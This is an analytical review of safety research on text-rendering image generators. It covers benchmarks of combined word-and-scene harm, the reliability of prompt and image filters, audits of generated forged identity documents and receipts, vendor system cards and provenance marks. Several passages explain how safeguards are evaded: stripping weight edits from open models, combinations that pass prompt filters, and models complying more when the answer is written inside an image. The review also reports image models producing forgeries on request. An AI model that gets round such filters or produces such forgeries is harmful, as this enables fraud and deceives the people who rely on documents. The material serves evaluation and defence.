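Staniszewski and colleagues say their method adds no computation. This is fair for image generation in SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, but Stable Diffusion 3 needs an additional run on the harmless prompt. All three models also need the language model that finds and rewrites the offensive wording.

The method's main limit as a safeguard is its first step, detecting offensive words. If the detector classifies "yellow fever" as harmless, the selected layers receive the original phrase and the model writes it. The method therefore improves only what a service can do after a prompt filter has found a problem.

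### Safeguards in models with public weights

Users of an open model can switch off negative prompts, Safe Diffusion and the layer replacement as easily as a prompt or image filter, because none of them alters the model's weights. Giakoumoglou and colleagues disabled the external filters and stress that a consumer graphics card and an openly available language model are enough to produce harmful images in large numbers.

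ESD, Safe-CLIP and encoder fine-tuning change the weights. Kumar and colleagues implemented AURA as an addition that runs during generation, but a developer could build it into the weights, because it multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed number.

A user can still reverse these changes. Replacing a retrained CLIP encoder with the original is especially easy if the original is public, as it is for Stable Diffusion 3. Undoing a change to the diffusion network takes more effort, though perhaps not much more. Staniszewski and colleagues used LoRA to improve SDXL's writing, and someone could use a similar method to teach a model offensive words again. Neither team tested how quickly this would work.

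A permanent change therefore mainly protects people who use the model as published and don't want to see abuse, including customers of companies that build on open models. It does little to stop someone determined to make an abusive image, who can also type the word onto a harmless picture with ordinary editing software. The people it does protect get a model that is much less useful for signs and posters, because current methods reduce its F1 score on ordinary words by a quarter to a third. A hosted service can avoid that loss by leaving the model unchanged and checking the prompt and finished image together.

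## Tests in which harmless words and harmless pictures combine into harm

A photograph of a man asleep at his desk is harmless, and so is a sign that reads "Employee of the month". If the sign hangs on the wall above him, viewers assume that it refers to him, notice that the praise doesn't fit and conclude that someone is mocking him. The same sign above a busy colleague would be a compliment.

Pragmatics, a branch of linguistics, studies how context determines the meaning of words. When a sign appears in a picture, the picture is part of the sign's context, so words that are acceptable on their own can insult, threaten or deceive when paired with a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues' "yellow fever" is an example.

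### A benchmark of 1,400 prompts

In 2024 Liu, Lai and colleagues measured how often image generators combine harmless words and a harmless scene into a harmful image when prompted to. They took 26 subjects from OpenAI's usage policy and had GPT-4 write prompts for each that described a scene and the words to appear in it. They removed prompts in which the scene or the words were unsafe alone, then kept the 10% of the rest that seemed most clearly unsafe. The final set has 500 prompts for hate speech, 400 for physical harm, 300 for fraud and 200 for pornography.

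Because the team selected the most harmful prompts, the results show what happens when someone tries to produce combined harm, not how often ordinary users see it. Some of the selected prompts also contain words or scenes that are questionable on their own. Some scenes show weapons or counterfeit goods, and the words in at least one published example include a racial slur.

Nine models each received all 1,400 prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that processes text and images, labelled the results. The unsafe rate is the share of images it labelled unsafe. The table also shows two OCR scores, one for exact matches with the requested text and a looser one that includes partial matches. All figures are percentages.

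| Model | Unsafe rate | Partial-text accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle | 69.1 | 48.4 | 2.5 |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2 | 50.4 | 8.6 |
| Proteus | 62.9 | 31.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 59.1 | 37.0 | 0.2 |
| SDXL | 44.4 | 18.5 | 0.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| GlyphControl | 31.7 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

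The figure for DALL·E 3 covers only the 76.9 per cent of requests that passed OpenAI's filter. If blocked requests count as safe, the model's unsafe rate falls to about 52 per cent. DALL·E 2's filter passed 90.4 per cent of requests, so counting the same way lowers that model's unsafe rate to about 23 per cent.

Safe Latent Diffusion is an open model with built-in guidance that steers it away from unsafe content. It produced almost no legible text, so its low unsafe rate isn't evidence that the guidance can detect harm that comes from words and pictures together.

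Physical harm had the highest unsafe rate of the four categories in every model. Within hate speech, the rate averaged 53 per cent for anti-immigrant prompts and 15 per cent for political satire. Liu, Lai and colleagues attribute the low figure to the models' difficulty drawing scenes that depend on background knowledge. These averages are approximate because some rows in the breakdown don't match the main results. For example, Safe Latent Diffusion averages about 29 per cent for hate speech in the breakdown but 7.6 per cent in the main table.

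The team later tested two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, which had unsafe rates of 57.0 and 47.4 per cent. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Liu and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper in July 2025, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the prompts on 2026 generators.

Zhu and colleagues ran the closest newer test of images with text, sending 669 requests for harmful diagrams, records and app screens to 11 generators. The generators rarely refused and often produced usable results. But the requested images served a harmful purpose from the start, so the findings don't show how current models handle words and scenes that are harmful only when combined.

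### How reliable the judge is

GPT-4o's instructions included OpenAI's policy, six worked examples and a set of rules. GPT-4o had to label an image safe if it contained no clear text, even if the picture itself was unsafe, and to ignore spelling mistakes that left the words understandable. An image counted as unsafe only if the picture and the words were each safe on their own but unsafe together.

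To check the labels, the team had people classify 482 images, half of them safe and half unsafe. GPT-4o agreed with people on 74.3 per cent of the images (75.7 per cent of the safe ones and 72.9 per cent of the unsafe ones). Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on only 53.9 per cent, barely better than guessing. In one published mistake, it called a mocking picture playful and innocent because it missed the connection between the words and the person shown.

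If GPT-4o had made errors at these rates for every model, the unsafe rate would be

measured rate = 0.729 · p + 0.243 · (1 − p)

where p is the true share of unsafe images. The result can't be below 24.3 per cent, because the judge would wrongly flag that many images even if all of them were safe. It also can't be above 72.9 per cent. Yet Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4 per cent, and DALL·E 3 scored 85.4 per cent on physical harm. Sampling error doesn't explain this, since the 95 per cent range for the error rate on safe images is about 19 to 30 per cent.

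The judge's error rates must therefore differ between models and categories. For instance, GPT-4o probably makes fewer errors on images from models that can't write, because illegible scribbles are easy to label safe under the rules.

This makes the exact levels unreliable. Under the formula, SDXL's measured 44 per cent would correspond to a true rate of 41 per cent, but OpenDalle's 69 per cent would correspond to 92 per cent. We can't apply such corrections with confidence when the error rates vary.

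The ranking is more trustworthy because random labelling errors shrink the differences between models but usually leave their order intact, and 62 points separate the top and bottom of the table. The small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. OpenDalle and DALL·E 3 differ by less than the sampling error, and a slight difference in the judge's accuracy could reverse the order of Proteus and DeepFloyd IF.

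### Writing ability and the unsafe rate

Liu, Lai and colleagues attribute the harm to the models' ability to write. The table supports a strong association. Ranking the nine models by partial-text accuracy and then by unsafe rate gives almost the same order, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 4 / (9 · 80) ≈ 0.97

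where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 1 would mean identical orders.

The correlation with exact match is weaker, at about 0.76, because six of the nine models wrote at most 0.2 per cent of the texts perfectly. GPT-4o labelled 44 per cent of SDXL's images unsafe, although SDXL almost never wrote a complete text correctly. The paper shows several garbled signs that still convey the insult, so a model needs only approximate spelling to cause harm.

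Nine models are too few to separate the effect of writing ability from the effects of other abilities that improve with it. Models that write better usually also draw the requested people, objects and actions more faithfully, and combined harm needs the right scene as well as the right words. The judge's rules also strengthen the association between writing ability and unsafe images, because only images with clear text can count as unsafe.

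Comparing images from a single model avoids some of these problems. For DALL·E 3, the team compared images in which OCR found none of the requested text correct with images in which it found all of it correct.

| Category | Unsafe rate, all images | No text correct | All text correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 63.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Physical harm | 85.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% |
| Fraud | 72.4% | 55.2% | 76.5% |

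The unsafe rate is 16 to 31 percentage points higher when the text is correct. Each row compares images from the same model, so differences between generators can't be the cause. But the prompts differ. Short phrases are easier to write and may also be blunter, which would raise the unsafe rate for reasons other than spelling. The groups with correct text are probably small too, since an exact-match rate of 8.6 per cent is only about 93 images across all four categories.

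The 81 per cent rate for physical harm is surprising, because OCR found none of the requested words in those images. Some may have contained text that GPT-4o could read but the OCR software couldn't. Contrary to its rules, GPT-4o may also have flagged scenes that looked dangerous without any words. That would help explain why physical harm has the highest rate in every model.

The best evidence that words matter comes from a test of image editing. The team used OpenDalle to draw the scenes from the hate speech prompts without any text, then used two older editing models, InstructPix2Pix and MagicBrush, to add the words. Both wrote very badly, and their unsafe rates were 1.8 and 3.4 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent when OpenDalle was given the complete prompts. The scenes alone therefore account for very little of the measured harm in this category, although the editing models also sometimes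 damaged the scenes.

Larger models also tend to have higher unsafe rates. For hate speech, the rate was about 30 per cent higher for the largest version of DeepFloyd IF than for the smallest, and about 32 per cent higher for SDXL's refiner, a second network that improves details, than for the base model. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. A larger model may draw better scenes as well as better letters, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

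Results from Proteus, a community model, weakly suggest that the ability to write words contributes to the unsafe rate. Its developers trained OpenDalle further, aiming to make it respond better to prompts. Proteus's partial-text accuracy is 17 points lower than OpenDalle's, and its unsafe rate is 6 points lower.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev show the opposite pattern. FLUX had higher partial-text accuracy, 63.5 per cent compared with 59.0, and produced more exact matches. But its unsafe rate was lower in all four categories, by almost 10 points on average. With 1,400 prompts per model, this difference is too large to be explained by sampling error. Once a model writes legibly, better spelling may matter less than how it draws the scene.

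### Combined harm without words

In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) later studied pairs of harmless things that suggest something harmful when they appear in the same picture, such as a syringe and white powder. They used 51 pairs and 5,851 prompts. None of the prompts depends on visual text, so the experiment shows how much prompt following can contribute by itself.

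They separated the ability to draw a pair from its harmful effect:

unsafe rate = share of images showing both things × share of those labelled unsafe

The table shows some of their results. Qwen-Image and GPT Image 2 received a smaller set of 510 prompts.

| Model | Both things present | Unsafe if both present | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 85.3% | 41.5% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 93.2% | 71.6% |
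| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.7% | 92.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT Image 2 | 87.8% | 95.8% | 84.1% |

If Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both things as reliably as FLUX.1, its unsafe rate would rise from 41 to about 85 per cent. About three quarters of the gap between the two models therefore comes from FLUX.1 following prompts more reliably. A similar effect probably contributes to the correlation of 0.97 in the 2024 benchmark, even though the requested words are part of the prompt.

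FLUX.1's figures are inflated because all the models were tested on prompts that had already worked on FLUX.1. The team generated images with FLUX.1 for about 80,000 candidate prompts and discarded the prompts whose image didn't match the intended pair. Three people then checked the remaining images for the intended harm.

The labels have limits too. If the classifier that Zhang, Liang and colleagues built for the benchmark learned to treat the presence of both things as unsafe, the middle column of the table would be close to 100 per cent whatever the picture showed. Their human experts agreed well but not perfectly, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

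The study also tested image editing, in which users supplied a harmless picture of one thing and asked the model to add the other. GPT Image 2 produced an unsafe result in 30 per cent of these cases, compared with 84 per cent for text prompts, mainly because it combined the two things much less often. When it did combine them, 73 per cent of the results were unsafe. A check on the written instruction is especially weak here, because half of the combination is in the uploaded picture.

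### What prompt filters and image filters caught

Liu, Lai and colleagues tested prompt filters on 1,400 unsafe prompts and 5,600 safe ones. They made the safe prompts from the unsafe ones by removing the scene or the words, or by replacing one of them with a harmless alternative. Many of the same scenes and phrases therefore appear in both sets, so a filter has to evaluate the combination to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

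The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. One prompt in five is unsafe, so a filter that passes everything scores 80 per cent.

| Prompt filter | Hate speech | Physical harm | Fraud | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Lists of banned words | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Similarity to policy descriptions | 79.5 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.0 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
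| GPT-3.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 80.3 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 76.8 |

The best result, 80.3 per cent on hate speech, is only 0.3 points better than the service would have scored by blocking nothing. Across the 2,500 hate speech prompts, it blocked only seven or eight more unsafe prompts than safe ones.

Accuracy does not measure the share of unsafe prompts a filter catches, and the team reports that figure only for the similarity filter. It caught 4.9 per cent of the unsafe hate speech prompts and less than 2 per cent in each of the other categories. Of the hate speech prompts it flagged, 27 per cent were unsafe, compared with the 20 per cent expected from flagging at random.

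The team also tried language models with 14 worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, reached at most 71.0 per cent. Vicuna 7B improved from 61.3 to 73.9 per cent when it had to break the question into parts: whether the scene was safe, whether the words were safe and what the two meant together.

A filter that scores below 80 per cent, the accuracy of passing everything, can still be useful, because it may catch most unsafe prompts and lose accuracy by blocking too many safe ones. The 71 per cent accuracy of o1-preview shows only that it wrongly blocked between 11 per cent of safe prompts, if it caught no unsafe ones, and 36 per cent, if it caught them all. The missing detection rates matter because a service might accept some false alarms in return for catching serious abuse.

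Another defence used a classifier on the image model's internal vectors instead of the prompt's wording. It scored 76.5 per cent without special training and 80.0 per cent after training on about 5,000 examples of combined harm. Passing everything would also score exactly 80.0 per cent, so the trained classifier may be doing little more than that.

The team tested image filters on 9,800 images from the seven open models. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, and by those labels 44.7 per cent of the images were unsafe. The next table compares the accuracy of three filters with that of passing every image or blocking every image, whichever is more accurate.

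| Category | Same decision for every image | Q16 | Multi-headed detector | Nudity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 59.9% | 65.0% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Physical harm | 57.5% | 60.9% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Fraud | 59.7% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 55.6% |
| Pornography | 62.2% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% |

Q16, a classifier based on CLIP, does slightly better in every category than a filter that gives every image the same answer. Its largest gain is 5 points, on hate speech. But the labels come from GPT-4o, and if GPT-4o agrees with people on about 74 per cent of images, a filter that matched human judgement perfectly would also score only about 74 per cent. Q16's 65 per cent is still poor, but it is only about 9 points below that.

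### Newer detectors

The prompt filters in the 2024 benchmark are old. A newer test by Zhang, Liang and colleagues had a much more encouraging detection rate, with a text classifier called NSFW-T catching 83 per cent of the prompts for their harmful pairs. But the published figures imply that it also flagged about 35 per cent of the safe prompts. Combining it with Q16 raised detection to 92 per cent and left the false-alarm rate about the same.

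The accuracy scores in this test are misleading in the opposite direction from those of 2024. About 92 per cent of the examples were unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored about 92 per cent, higher than the combined filter's 90 per cent.

Most image filters did badly. The Stable Diffusion filter caught none of the unsafe images, the multi-headed detector caught 21 per cent and Q16 caught 53 per cent. After additional training, the multi-headed detector caught 91 per cent when its training data included the pairs used in the test, but only 68 per cent when the pairs were new. About half of the images it flagged in the test with new pairs were safe.

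*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) gives results for more recent models on a related problem, where several harmless images are harmful as a set. The test joined the images into one picture before showing them to the detectors.

| Detector | Harmful sets caught | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Tencent IMS | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.4% | 1.1% |
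| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 9.8% |

The general models catch far more harmful sets than the dedicated moderation services, OpenAI Omni and Tencent IMS, but their false alarms would be a serious problem for a large service. If one set in a hundred were harmful, only about 7 per cent of the sets Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged would be harmful.

Automated judging also remains difficult. GPT-5.4 labelled 74.2 per cent of the sets correctly, which is about how often GPT-4o agreed with people in 2024, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. If the 2024 benchmark were rerun with a newer judge, people would still need to check the results carefully.

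### Why cleaning the training data cannot suffice

Liu, Lai and colleagues concede that removing every pair with combined harm from the training data would not solve the problem. A generator can learn to draw an office from one set of images and to write "Employee of the month" from another. If it can draw 10,000 scenes and write 10,000 phrases, it can produce 100 million combinations, and very few of them need to have appeared in its training data.

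*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) makes the general point that models may combine concepts they have seen only in separate images. Visual text makes this even easier, because a model that can spell isn't limited to phrases from its training set. The character-aware generators of 2022 indicate this, since they could write rare words.

Removing the parts instead of the combinations can work when a part is harmful by itself, but here the parts are useful. To prevent the picture of the sleeping employee, a developer would have to remove people asleep at desks or signs with ordinary praise, and other scenes would still allow the same joke.

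Experiments on finished models show a similar drawback. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested nine methods for suppressing concepts on SDXL, using ten of their harmful pairs. The most effective lowered the unsafe rate from 77 to 55 per cent, but it also made the model worse at unrelated prompts. The model drew the requested things for 71 per cent of those prompts, down from 89 per cent. Most of the safety gain came from the model failing to draw both things in the pair. When both appeared, the share of unsafe images fell only from 94 to 87 per cent.

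The meaning of a combination can also change after training. A new joke or political event may turn a harmless phrase into an insult when it appears next to a particular group, and nobody cleaning the training data could have anticipated this.

Cleaning the training data might still help when a prompt doesn't specify the words. A model asked for a picture of a protest has to make up the slogans, and if hateful slogans often accompany certain groups in its training data, it may reproduce that association. The 2024 benchmark can't measure this because its prompts specify the words. To test it, developers would have to train two generators on data that differs only in whether it includes the harmful pairs, then compare the words in their images when the prompts don't specify any.

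## Evidence from deployed services: forged documents, false evidence and developers' safeguards

Image generators that write legibly are now mass-market products. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its users create 4 billion images a week in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and through its developer interface (API). The Next Web pointed out that nobody had independently audited OpenAI's earlier figure of 3 billion. If the new figure is right, one harmful image in a million would mean 4,000 a week.

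Receipts and identity cards consist largely of text. Each word on a forged one can be harmless in itself, because the harm comes from passing the document off as genuine.

### An audit of forged identity documents

AI or Not (2026), a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated content, asked 16 commercial image models from 14 developers for passports, driving licences and national identity cards. The company received a document of some quality in 69 of 75 attempts (92 per cent). No model refused every request.

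The 92 per cent figure includes crude results. AI or Not's own account of the test describes the 69 successes as "an attempt at an ID". Only five models produced documents that looked realistic enough to deceive a human reviewer: Google's Gemini with Nano Banana, ChatGPT with Images 2.0, Recraft v4, Grok and Imagen 4 Ultra. The press release doesn't give how many of the 69 documents were realistic. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reported that most of the 16 could generate realistic documents, but the audit doesn't support that claim.

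Seventy-five attempts are also too few to rank the models. They average fewer than five per model and are spread over 17 countries and a number of US states. The release refers to the 16 most populous states but lists 17 and omits Ohio.

Consumer apps and APIs differed most clearly on documents for children. ChatGPT and Recraft refused these requests in their apps but fulfilled them through their APIs, while the other three models produced realistic documents in the apps as well. AI or Not concludes that the safeguard is in the app, not the model. That is plausible, but the audit can't show which check caused the refusals.

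AI or Not judged the documents by how they looked to people. It did not test whether they would pass an identity check, which it says is a separate question. These checks may read a passport's machine-readable lines or a licence's barcode and test whether the data are consistent, so a convincing picture can still fail. The audit therefore shows what the models can draw, but it is not evidence that anyone has used such a document to open a bank account.

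AI or Not also has a commercial interest in the findings. On the download page for *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026), the company advertises that its detector recognised 100 per cent of the generated documents. A detector that labelled every document fake would get the same score, and the page gives no error rate for genuine documents.

In a similar test for the fact-checking website Dismislab, Abrar asked four AI models to alter Bangladeshi identity cards. Anthropic's Claude attempted some of the changes while repeatedly warning that forging a card was illegal, and refused to change the signature. This supports the audit's general finding that refusals are inconsistent, but it doesn't independently confirm the 92 per cent figure.

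### Faked receipts: attempts, admissions and losses

Expense claims offer better evidence of actual misuse. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reported that AI had overtaken templates from dubious websites as the most common way to fake a receipt. The data come from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. In March 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4o image generation, which could write reliably. None of the fake receipts AppZen flagged that month were AI-generated, compared with 70.8 per cent by mid-May 2026.

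Business2Community's *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* reports that AppZen flagged 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, with claims totalling $148,143. The average claim was about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates, and the median was $32. The total comes to only about $850 per company over 14 months, but it excludes any fakes the software missed.

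The 70.8 per cent is a share of flagged fakes, not of all receipts, so it could have risen without any increase in fraud if people who used to download templates switched to AI. AppZen's software may also have become better at recognising generated images.

Surveys suggest far more widespread use. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* reports that 40 per cent of American respondents had generated a fake receipt for a business expense. Nineteen per cent had invented a purchase, 15 per cent had raised the price of a real one, and 6 per cent, about one in seven of those who admitted faking a receipt, had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. Business2Community treats the three figures as shares of those who admitted faking a receipt, but they add up to 40, so they must be shares of all American respondents.

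Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* reports that 29 per cent of the British professionals surveyed admitted to using AI to generate or manipulate receipts. Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 professionals online in each country covered in May 2026, and Emburse gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in who was selected, not for misunderstood questions or careless answers.

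These surveys are hard to reconcile with AppZen's data. If the 174 companies averaged only 100 employees each, the 745 people whose receipts AppZen flagged would be about 4 per cent of the workforce, and a smaller share if the companies were larger. Perhaps most fakes escape detection, or many people who generated a receipt never submitted it, or the surveys may overstate the practice. Both AppZen and Emburse sell expense software and benefit when employers worry about fraud.

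Neither source establishes how much money employers lost. Dagens PS's *Arméchef förfalskade kvitton för 83 000 kronor* points out that AppZen's sums are what employees tried to claim. It also cites the payment company Ramp, which flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices in the first 90 days of using a new AI tool. That figure isn't limited to generated invoices, and some of the flagged invoices may not have been paid.

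In the one confirmed payment the article describes, a former manager in the Norwegian army received 82,393 Norwegian kroner for a family holiday he had presented as a business trip. He has admitted fraud and forgery, but he altered the documents with ordinary editing software, not an image generator. None of these reports links a paid claim to a generated image, and there seems to be no comparable count of generated notices or screenshots.

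### Images that look harmless but deceive

FVH-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, tests a wider range of deceptive and dangerous images. FVH stands for functional visual harm, meaning harm from what an image helps someone do and not only from what it shows. The 669 prompts cover five functions:

- Action enablement helps people carry out something harmful, for example with a diagram.
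- Evidence fabrication produces false records or credentials.
- Interface simulation imitates an app or website.
- Authority mimicry makes misleading information look official.
- Persuasive packaging makes harmful content attractive to a particular audience.

Each prompt also belongs to one of ten risk areas, such as financial fraud, forged credentials, medical misinformation or harassment. Language models drafted 750 candidate prompts. Five people then reviewed those that passed an automated review, and at least four had to accept each one.

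Three AI models then scored each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it contained the intended harmful content and how usable it was for the intended purpose. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Requests refused | Harmful content | Usability | Images scoring above 4 for harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 4.93 | 4.20 | 95% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 4.59 | 3.84 | 62% |
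| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 4.84 | 4.06 | 86% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5% | 4.37 | 3.73 | 38% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.0% | 4.76 | 4.18 | 79% |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.4% | 3.68 | 3.46 | 17% |

Of the 11 models tested, GPT Image 2 refused the most requests, at 36 of 669. The average refusal rate was 2.45 per cent. Models that followed their prompts better also produced more usable harmful images, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The models with the lowest harm scores therefore seem to be less capable rather than better safeguarded.

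To estimate how much visual text contributes, Zhu and colleagues compared images after accounting for the model and the prompt. The quality of an image's text and data had a correlation of 0.44 with its harmful-content score, the highest of five aspects of image quality. Structure and layout had the highest correlation with usability, at 0.43. The figure of 0.44 doesn't mean that text causes 44 per cent of the harm. The same AI judges scored both image quality and harm, so a favourable overall judgement of an image may have raised both scores.

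Five people compared 100 images with plain-text versions of the same content and rated the images more useful for all five harmful functions. The gap was largest for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces, which depend on looking like the real thing. Many of these images therefore need both legible words and a layout that makes the words believable.

Fabricated evidence still had the lowest usability of the five functions, at 3.57, compared with 4.09 for persuasive packaging. This fits the identity-document audit, in which most models returned an image but only five produced a convincing document. A forged record has to match a real format, whereas a misleading poster can have almost any design.

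The automated scores agreed well with people's judgements on 300 images, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. But the team measured how useful the images appeared, not whether they deceived anyone, and its prompts don't reflect how often users make such requests.

### What OpenAI checks

When OpenAI released GPT-4o image generation, its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) listed the ability to render text and instructional diagrams among the features that create new risks. The addendum also explained that the model is autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier diffusion models.

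The system has three layers of checks. First, the chat model can refuse to start the image generator. A prompt filter then examines the request and any uploaded picture. Finally, an image filter examines the result. This last filter includes a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies from both text and pictures. The design addresses a weakness of the older filters. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's services let through most of their prompts for combined harm.

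OpenAI tested the layers on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to obtain forbidden images. With the prompt and image filters alone, 95.5 per cent of the outcomes complied with its policies, and adding refusals by the chat model raised this to 97.1 per cent. But the refusals also reduced the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent. On prompts chosen to resemble everyday use, the refusals made almost no difference to either figure.

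The document gives no separate results for visual text or forged documents. It acknowledges that users may bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. No image filter can reliably detect such bullying, because the necessary context is outside the picture.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is more informative because it reports what each filter caught. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden images and temporarily ignored the filters' decisions so that it could compare the filters on the same images. An automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which images were unsafe. For thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws, OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to get enough unsafe images.

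| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe rate before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Unsafe images caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe images caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Caught by the image filter only | 18.8% | 39.7% |

The last row follows from the rows for the prompt filter and for both filters together. In instant mode, a service that checked only prompts would have missed 156 of the 685 unsafe images, and the image filter caught 129 of those. The prompt filter caught 60 images that the image filter missed.

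The prompt filter did much worse in thinking mode. OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe images, which may have removed the obvious cases and left those with prompts that look harmless. The filter also can't check what the system adds while planning the image.

In both modes, about 99 per cent of attempts ended without an unsafe image reaching the user, including those that produced safe images. Yet GPT Image 2, the version of this model offered to developers, refused only 5 per cent of the FVH-Bench requests. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team defined harm. OpenAI's grader applied the company's policies, while Zhu and colleagues asked whether an image would serve a harmful purpose. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of its prompts were for false records or interfaces, so its overall rate may be a poor guide to how the safeguards handle those requests.

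OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the next version, reports results by policy area but has no area for forged documents. They may fall under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", where Sunburst, the more precise of the two new models, showed an unsafe image in 2.9 per cent of attempts. The published percentages fit a test of 245 prompts in which the safeguards blocked 25 and let 7 unsafe images through. For sexual content, they fit 172 blocked and 1 unsafe image let through. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the safeguards are better at recognising nudity than harmful plans and deceptions.

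On the same prompts, the overall share of unsafe images shown was 1.1 per cent for Sunburst, 1.4 per cent for the faster model, Flare, and 1.6 per cent for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. These results are for September's models, which Images 2.6 has since replaced.

### Written instructions inside an image

An image generator that can fill a page with legible writing can also give dangerous instructions. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins, and had a bioweapons expert examine the results. In a few cases, the expert found the content accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI therefore applied the precautions it uses for models with high biological capability, and its image filter now checks every input and output against a special policy for such pictures.

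OpenAI adapted tests designed for language models to evaluate Images 2.5. The image model had to write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber capability, but OpenAI kept the biological precautions.

Safety training for written answers doesn't necessarily carry over to pictures. In *TY=>0*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a Gemini image model fulfilled harmful requests more often as text in an image than as plain text, by an average of 43.8 percentage points.

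### What Google publishes

Google gives much less information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, reports that human raters preferred the model's writing to that of four competing or earlier models. The card also lists small text, long paragraphs and full pages as weaknesses, which would make a dense official document harder to forge than a simple receipt.

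The card lists six kinds of content that Google's policies are meant to prevent, including hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. The list doesn't include fraud or forged documents, though Google presents it as partial. The safeguards include filtered training data, further training with human feedback and "safety filtering" in the product. The card doesn't explain whether that filtering applies to the prompt, the image or both, and gives no results.

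Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for a later model, lists the same weaknesses in writing text and again gives no safety figures. Outsiders therefore can't compare Google's safeguards with OpenAI's from the companies' own documents, though the missing figures don't show that Google's filters are weaker. On FVH-Bench, Google's four models refused between 2.5 and 3.0 per cent of requests, a somewhat smaller share than OpenAI's two models refused.

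### What provenance marks can establish

Provenance marks record where an image came from. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching this information to the file as metadata. Google DeepMind's SynthID is an invisible watermark in the image itself. OpenAI attached C2PA data to GPT-4o's images from the start, added a watermark with Images 2.0 and adopted SynthID with Images 2.5. Google's Nano Banana Pro also uses SynthID. BGR's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator* reports that the Gemini app can identify images made with Google's AI.

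A valid mark is good evidence that a particular company's tool produced or edited the image, but it doesn't show that the content is false. Some people in Emburse's survey said they had generated a receipt to replace a lost one for a genuine purchase. Their image would carry the same mark as a receipt for a dinner that never took place.

A missing mark proves even less, because the image may be a real photograph or come from a generator that adds no marks. The head of AI or Not, who calls marks a "birth certificate" for AI content, says they can also disappear in ordinary handling. His company sells an alternative to marks, but OpenAI also concedes that no single method solves the problem.

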